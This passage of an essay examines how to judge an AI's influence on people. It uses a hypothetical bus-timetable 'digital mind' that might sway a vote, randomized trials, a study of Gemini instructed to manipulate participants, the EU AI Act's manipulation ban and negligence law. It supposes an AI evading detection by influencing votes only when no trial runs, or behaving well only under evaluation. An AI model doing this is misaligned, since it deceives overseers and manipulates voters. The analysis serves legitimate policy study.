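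The council could instead copy the condition that Lau and colleagues place on interrupts, and control what the digital mind's choices may depend on. It might let the digital mind use fuel prices and passenger numbers but nothing about politics. That would make it much harder for the digital mind to choose a timetable for its effect on the vote, although passenger numbers might reveal something about how residents will vote. But if the new timetable happened to save fuel, the digital mind could still choose it, and the yes-share would rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

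## Judging by measured effects and by what should have been foreseen

The council could detect that rise without knowing anything about the market by running the new timetable in some districts, keeping the old one in the others, and comparing the votes. It would then be judging the digital mind by what happened. It could also judge the mind by what it should have known would happen, as courts often do with people. Under either test, an agent can be at fault even if its own causal model shows no influence.

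### Why random assignment finds routes that nobody modelled

Suppose the council draws lots to decide which districts get the new timetable. The lottery ignores the districts' wealth, politics and distance from the market, so the two groups differ in these respects only by chance. If they then vote differently by more than chance would explain, the timetable must be the reason. The difference

average yes-share under the new timetable − average yes-share under the old one

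estimates the total effect, along all routes together. It includes votes that changed because residents missed the opponents, because the buses ran late, or because of something nobody has thought of. The council doesn't need a list of mediators, and the digital mind's beliefs don't enter the calculation.

Small effects are hard to detect, however. Suppose yes-shares under the same timetable vary between districts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With n districts in each group, the standard error of the difference is

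0.05 × √(2/n)

With 10 districts in each group, this is about 0.022, so an effect of 0.10 would stand out. But the trial would need about 98 districts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, the limit in the council's rule. The timetable may therefore still break the rule even if a trial with 10 districts in each group finds "no significant effect".

### When the groups affect each other

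The comparison assumes that the new timetable affects only the districts that have it. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference between units. Residents of different districts work together and talk about politics, so if one resident misses a conversation at the market, a colleague from another district may hear something different from her.

Suppose a district's yes-share depends on its own timetable, D, and on the share p of all districts with the new one:

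yes-share = 0.45 + 0.07D + 0.03p

If the whole town switches to the new timetable, the yes-share rises from 0.45 to 0.55. In a trial that switches half the districts, the yes-share is 0.535 in those districts and 0.465 in the others. The trial shows an effect of 0.07 instead of 0.10 because the new timetable also changes votes in the districts that keep the old one.

The error can go the other way. If the opponents have fewer visitors at their stall, they might use the spare time to canvass in the districts that kept the old timetable. If this lowered the yes-share there to 0.43 while the other districts voted yes at 0.55, the trial would show a difference of 0.12.

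Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns instead of districts. They can also assign different values of p to different towns and then draw lots for districts within each town. Comparing old-timetable districts in high-p and low-p towns shows the effect that spreads. Both designs need many towns that are separate enough not to influence each other. Researchers therefore still need causal knowledge about where the influence stops, though not about how it works.

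### A platform experiment

During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, some users chosen at random saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's usual algorithm. The team published the study in *Science* in 2023.

Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But surveys found no significant change in their political polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

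This is good evidence that switching one user's feed for three months does little to these attitudes, but weaker evidence about what the algorithm does to a society. Most of each user's friends kept the usual feed, and publishers kept writing for it, so any influence through friends or publishers reached both groups. Most of the users had also used algorithmic feeds for years, and three months may be too short to undo the effects.

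The experiment also compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that users did not normally get. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation.

### An experiment on manipulation by a language model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion, from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

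The chat had two versions. In one, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In the other, it had the same sort of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

On public policy, both versions of the chat strengthened or reversed opinions more often than the cards did, and got more people to sign petitions. They had larger effects on financial choices than on policy, and more people also put bonus money into the investments. They had the least effect on health choices, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened opinions less often than the cards did.

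The researchers also used a language model to search the public policy chats for manipulative techniques. It detected them in 30.3 per cent of responses from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8 per cent from the version that was not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions about policy, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with smaller changes. An auditor who only counted manipulative techniques would have thought the instructed version much more influential.

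The measured changes include the effects of good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The measure also compares the model only with one-sided cards, not with leaving people alone, so the measured effect is zero if the cards and the model shift opinions equally.

The participants answered straight after the chat, so the studies can't show whether the changes lasted. Each person talked to the model alone, so the studies didn't measure any influence on friends and family. The results may not apply to other countries, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

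### Outcomes that nobody measures

An experiment can detect influence by an unknown route only if it affects an outcome that somebody measures. If the council compares only votes, it will not notice that residents have lost friends they used to meet at the market.

Measuring everything creates another problem. Suppose the council measures 20 independent outcomes, none of which the timetable affects, and uses the usual 5 per cent test for each. The chance of at least one false alarm is

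1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The council can apply a stricter test to each outcome, but it will then miss more small effects. It has to decide in advance which outcomes matter most, and that decision reflects its own ideas about what the timetable might do.

Slow influence is even harder to measure, because changes too small to detect in one trial can add up over many steps. The council could keep a few districts on the old timetable for years as a comparison, but their residents would then go without any improvements. People would also move between districts, which would mix the groups.

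### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that can apply even if nobody intended to influence anyone. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies and public bodies from selling or using AI systems that employ subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

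According to the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system can break the ban even if neither its provider nor its user meant it to manipulate anyone. For example, it may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by exploiting human feedback. The ban could therefore cover a system like the therapist model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings.

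Under the guidelines, authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets. That test could miss the therapist model, which gave harmful advice to only a small minority of users. The European Commission therefore lets authorities consider particular individuals when manipulation is tailored to them. Authorities can also act before harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely.

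Under the guidelines, it is still particularly relevant whether the provider or user could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable precautions. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life. A system's manipulative behaviour also falls outside the ban on purposefully manipulative techniques if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken precautions against any likely significant harm.

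The bus timetable would probably be legal. A digital mind that cut market buses to win votes might be using a purposefully manipulative technique, since under the guidelines a system can have manipulative objectives of its own. But one with the no-market model would be changing votes incidentally. In either case, an authority would have to show significant harm. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a changed vote is not clearly any of these.

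Another gap is that an AI system could change people's preferences now and their behaviour much later. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) raised this problem with a draft of the ban and argued that the ban should cover preferences as well. The final text still refers to behaviour, although the guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs and say that the timing of the harm does not matter.

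### How authorities have applied the ban

The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The ban has applied since February 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

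Authorities have little experience enforcing the EU's bans on AI practices. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states consulted saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had so few concrete cases. The Commission thinks the most harmful chatbots for mental health support and the most harmful addictive designs may already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described a matter involving incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement, so authorities seem not to have tested the manipulation ban before then.

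The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these bans without intending such output if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The new bans took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

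That test is much easier to apply to images than to influence. An inspector can ask a system for a forbidden image and see whether it produces one, but she would need many towns and many elections to reproduce the effect of a bus timetable on a vote.

### What a reasonable person would have known

Under the law of negligence, a person who did not foresee the harm they caused can still be liable for failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a farmer stacked his hay so badly that it caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgement, even if his judgement was poor. The court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent man.

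If courts treated the digital mind the same way, the market's absence from its causal model would be no defence. They would ask whether a reasonable bus operator would have known that people talk politics at the market.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the harm, L:

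B < P × L

Suppose a survey of market visitors would cost €2,000 and reveal the problem in time. A reasonable operator would see a 5 per cent chance that the new timetable decides the vote, and the council values preventing this at €100,000. Then P × L is €5,000, which is more than the survey costs, so it is negligent to skip it. In the no-market model, P is zero and the survey looks like a waste of money. The verdict depends on whose estimate of P the court uses.

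Two lawsuits over the same fire ended differently because the evidence differed on what the ship's operators should have foreseen. In 1951, a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire. The owner of a damaged wharf sued and lost because the judges accepted that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships won their case after the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk.

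### Deliberate ignorance

Wilful blindness covers people who suspect something and avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

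This doctrine would cover a digital mind that was almost sure its timetable would change votes and refused to look at the evidence. It would probably not cover the earlier one that saw a 30 per cent chance and declined a free study, since 30 per cent is not a high probability. It also would not cover a system that suspected nothing because its developers had selected it for having a narrow causal model, though in that case the developers themselves might be wilfully blind.

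Wilful blindness depends on what the defendant suspects, so it depends more on the agent's model than negligence does. It is useful mainly where a rule requires actual knowledge, as the subjective definition of intention does.

### Harm that passes through other people

Courts also must decide whether someone is responsible for harm that another person's choice helped cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the chain of responsibility. If a man leaves a ladder against a wall and a burglar climbs it, we mainly blame the burglar.

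A ban on influence can't adopt this principle unchanged. Each resident chooses freely how to vote, so her vote would break the causal chain between the timetable and the result. The principle would also clear an agent that worked through a newspaper editor, if the editor decided for herself what to print.

The law makes exceptions when a person had a duty to guard against what others might do. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped while their guards slept, then damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be responsible, because this was the kind of thing that might happen if nobody watched them. A ban on influence could include a similar duty, making the agent responsible for foreseeable effects on people's choices, no matter how many other people's decisions came in between.

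### Whether an obstacle must be someone's responsibility

In a related debate, political philosophers disagree about when an obstacle makes a person unfree and not just unable to do something. David Miller argued in *Constraints on Freedom* (1983) that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if somebody else is morally responsible for it. By "responsible" he means answerable, not necessarily to blame. A prison guard is answerable for locking a cell even if the prisoner deserves to be there.

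Suppose a woman is working in a room that opens only from the outside. If a colleague locks the door knowing she is there, or without checking the room when he should have, she is unfree to leave. If the wind blows the door shut, she is stuck but not unfree. She becomes unfree if a caretaker then fails to make his evening round, because he is now responsible for the obstacle.

Miller's reason is that calling someone unfree implies that somebody owes her a justification. Nobody can ask the wind for one.

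Felix Oppenheim objected in 1985 that this makes freedom depend on moral judgements. People who disagree about the caretaker's duties would have to disagree about whether the woman is free, even if they agreed about every physical fact. He wanted a descriptive concept of freedom, under which other people make her unfree if they cause the obstacle. Matthew Kramer defended a causal view in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), and Kristján Kristjánsson defended a responsibility view in *Social Freedom* (1996).

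The causal and responsibility views differ when a colleague checks the room carefully, fails to see the woman asleep behind a cabinet, and locks the door. He has made her unfree on the causal view, but probably not on the responsibility view, because he did everything anyone could ask of him. The causal view seems better from her perspective, since her options are the same as if he had locked her in on purpose. But its defenders have to say which human causes count, because even when the wind blows the door shut, the carpenter who hung it helped to cause the obstacle.

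In the bus town, a resident who can no longer reach the market faces an obstacle that the digital mind caused. On the causal view, the digital mind has made her less free, whatever its model contains. On the responsibility view, we first have to ask whether it owed her a bus or should have considered her need for one. Even if its model left out the market, it would still bear some responsibility, because it knew it was running fewer buses.

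Neither view settles whether it wrongly influenced her vote, because on both views she is as free to vote no as before. A ban on influence protects how people form their opinions as well as what they can do. But the same choice remains between counting every effect the agent causes and counting only those it is answerable for.

### Whose foresight sets the standard

If the ban counts only effects the agent should have foreseen, someone has to decide what it should have foreseen. This is difficult when the agent knows more than any human. Whether the bus timetable violates the ban can depend on which of three possible standards is used and how hard the timetable's effect was to predict.

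| How hard the effect was to predict | Reasonable person | Comparably capable mind | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent human operator would have predicted it | Violation | Violation | Liable |
| Only a highly capable mind would have predicted it | No violation, unless the agent did predict it | Violation | Liable |
| Nobody could have predicted it | No violation | No violation | Liable |

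If the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, the digital mind with the no-market model violates the ban. A human operator who knew the town would probably realise that fewer market-day buses mean fewer visitors to the opponents' stall.

But suppose that moving the last bus by ten minutes changes which neighbours walk home together, and this changes votes. No human would foresee that, so a digital mind that had found the pattern in its data could exploit it and still meet the human standard. American tort law offers a way to prevent this, because it takes a person's superior knowledge into account. For example, a doctor who knows about a rare risk can't defend herself by saying that most people don't know about it.

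With this addition, the digital mind is responsible for whatever it foresees and whatever a reasonable person would foresee. It can therefore no longer gain from knowing less than a human, but it can still gain by not learning more than a human knows, because it may not use any further route of influence it discovers.

The council could instead ask what a comparably capable mind, with the same data and computing power, would have predicted if it had looked carefully. The digital mind would then be answerable for the subtle route even if it had never investigated that route.

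People can't work out for themselves what such a mind would have predicted. The council could ask several other AI systems, but it should do so before the vote and keep their answers sealed, since almost any result seems predictable afterwards. Even then, systems with similar training may all miss the same routes. Their developers might also prefer narrow models, which would lower the standard for everyone.

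Courts have faced that last problem before. In 1932, an American appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand, writing for the court, held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A council could likewise decide that operators should model political effects even if none of them do.

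Under **strict liability**, a person is legally responsible for the harm she causes even if she took every reasonable precaution. Many legal systems apply this rule to people who keep dangerous animals. The operator would have to pay for any effect on the vote, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

This removes the reward for ignorance. Take the digital mind that would save 0.5 points with the new timetable and sees a 30 per cent chance that it raises the yes-share by 0.10. Suppose the council charges it 20 points per unit of yes-share, so that an effect of 0.10 costs 2 points. Without the free study, the new timetable is worth

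0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1

so it keeps the old timetable and gets nothing. With the study, it gets 0.35 points on average, as before. It therefore wants the study, which it had a reason to avoid under the ban on expected effects.

But strict liability penalizes influence instead of forbidding it. If the digital mind values the yes-share at 10 points per unit, a rise of 0.10 is worth 1 point to it, so a penalty of 2 points is enough to deter it if detection is certain. If the council detects the effect only with probability q, the expected penalty is 2q, and the digital mind gains from influencing the vote whenever q is below 0.5. It would then benefit from making its influence hard to measure, for example by influencing votes only when no trial is running. The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that behaves well during evaluations and misbehaves afterwards.

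The operator would also pay for accidental effects. A late bus might change a few votes in a way nobody could have predicted or prevented, and charging for it would discourage the operator from running buses at all. The council could set a minimum effect below which it charges nothing, but it would then need a trial large enough to determine whether the timetable's effect exceeds that minimum.

Money cannot restore a fair vote either. The council could repeat the vote after giving residents a chance to hear both sides, but it would first have to show that the timetable had changed the result. With one town and no comparison group, its only evidence would be the polls' prediction of 0.45 and the actual count of 0.55.
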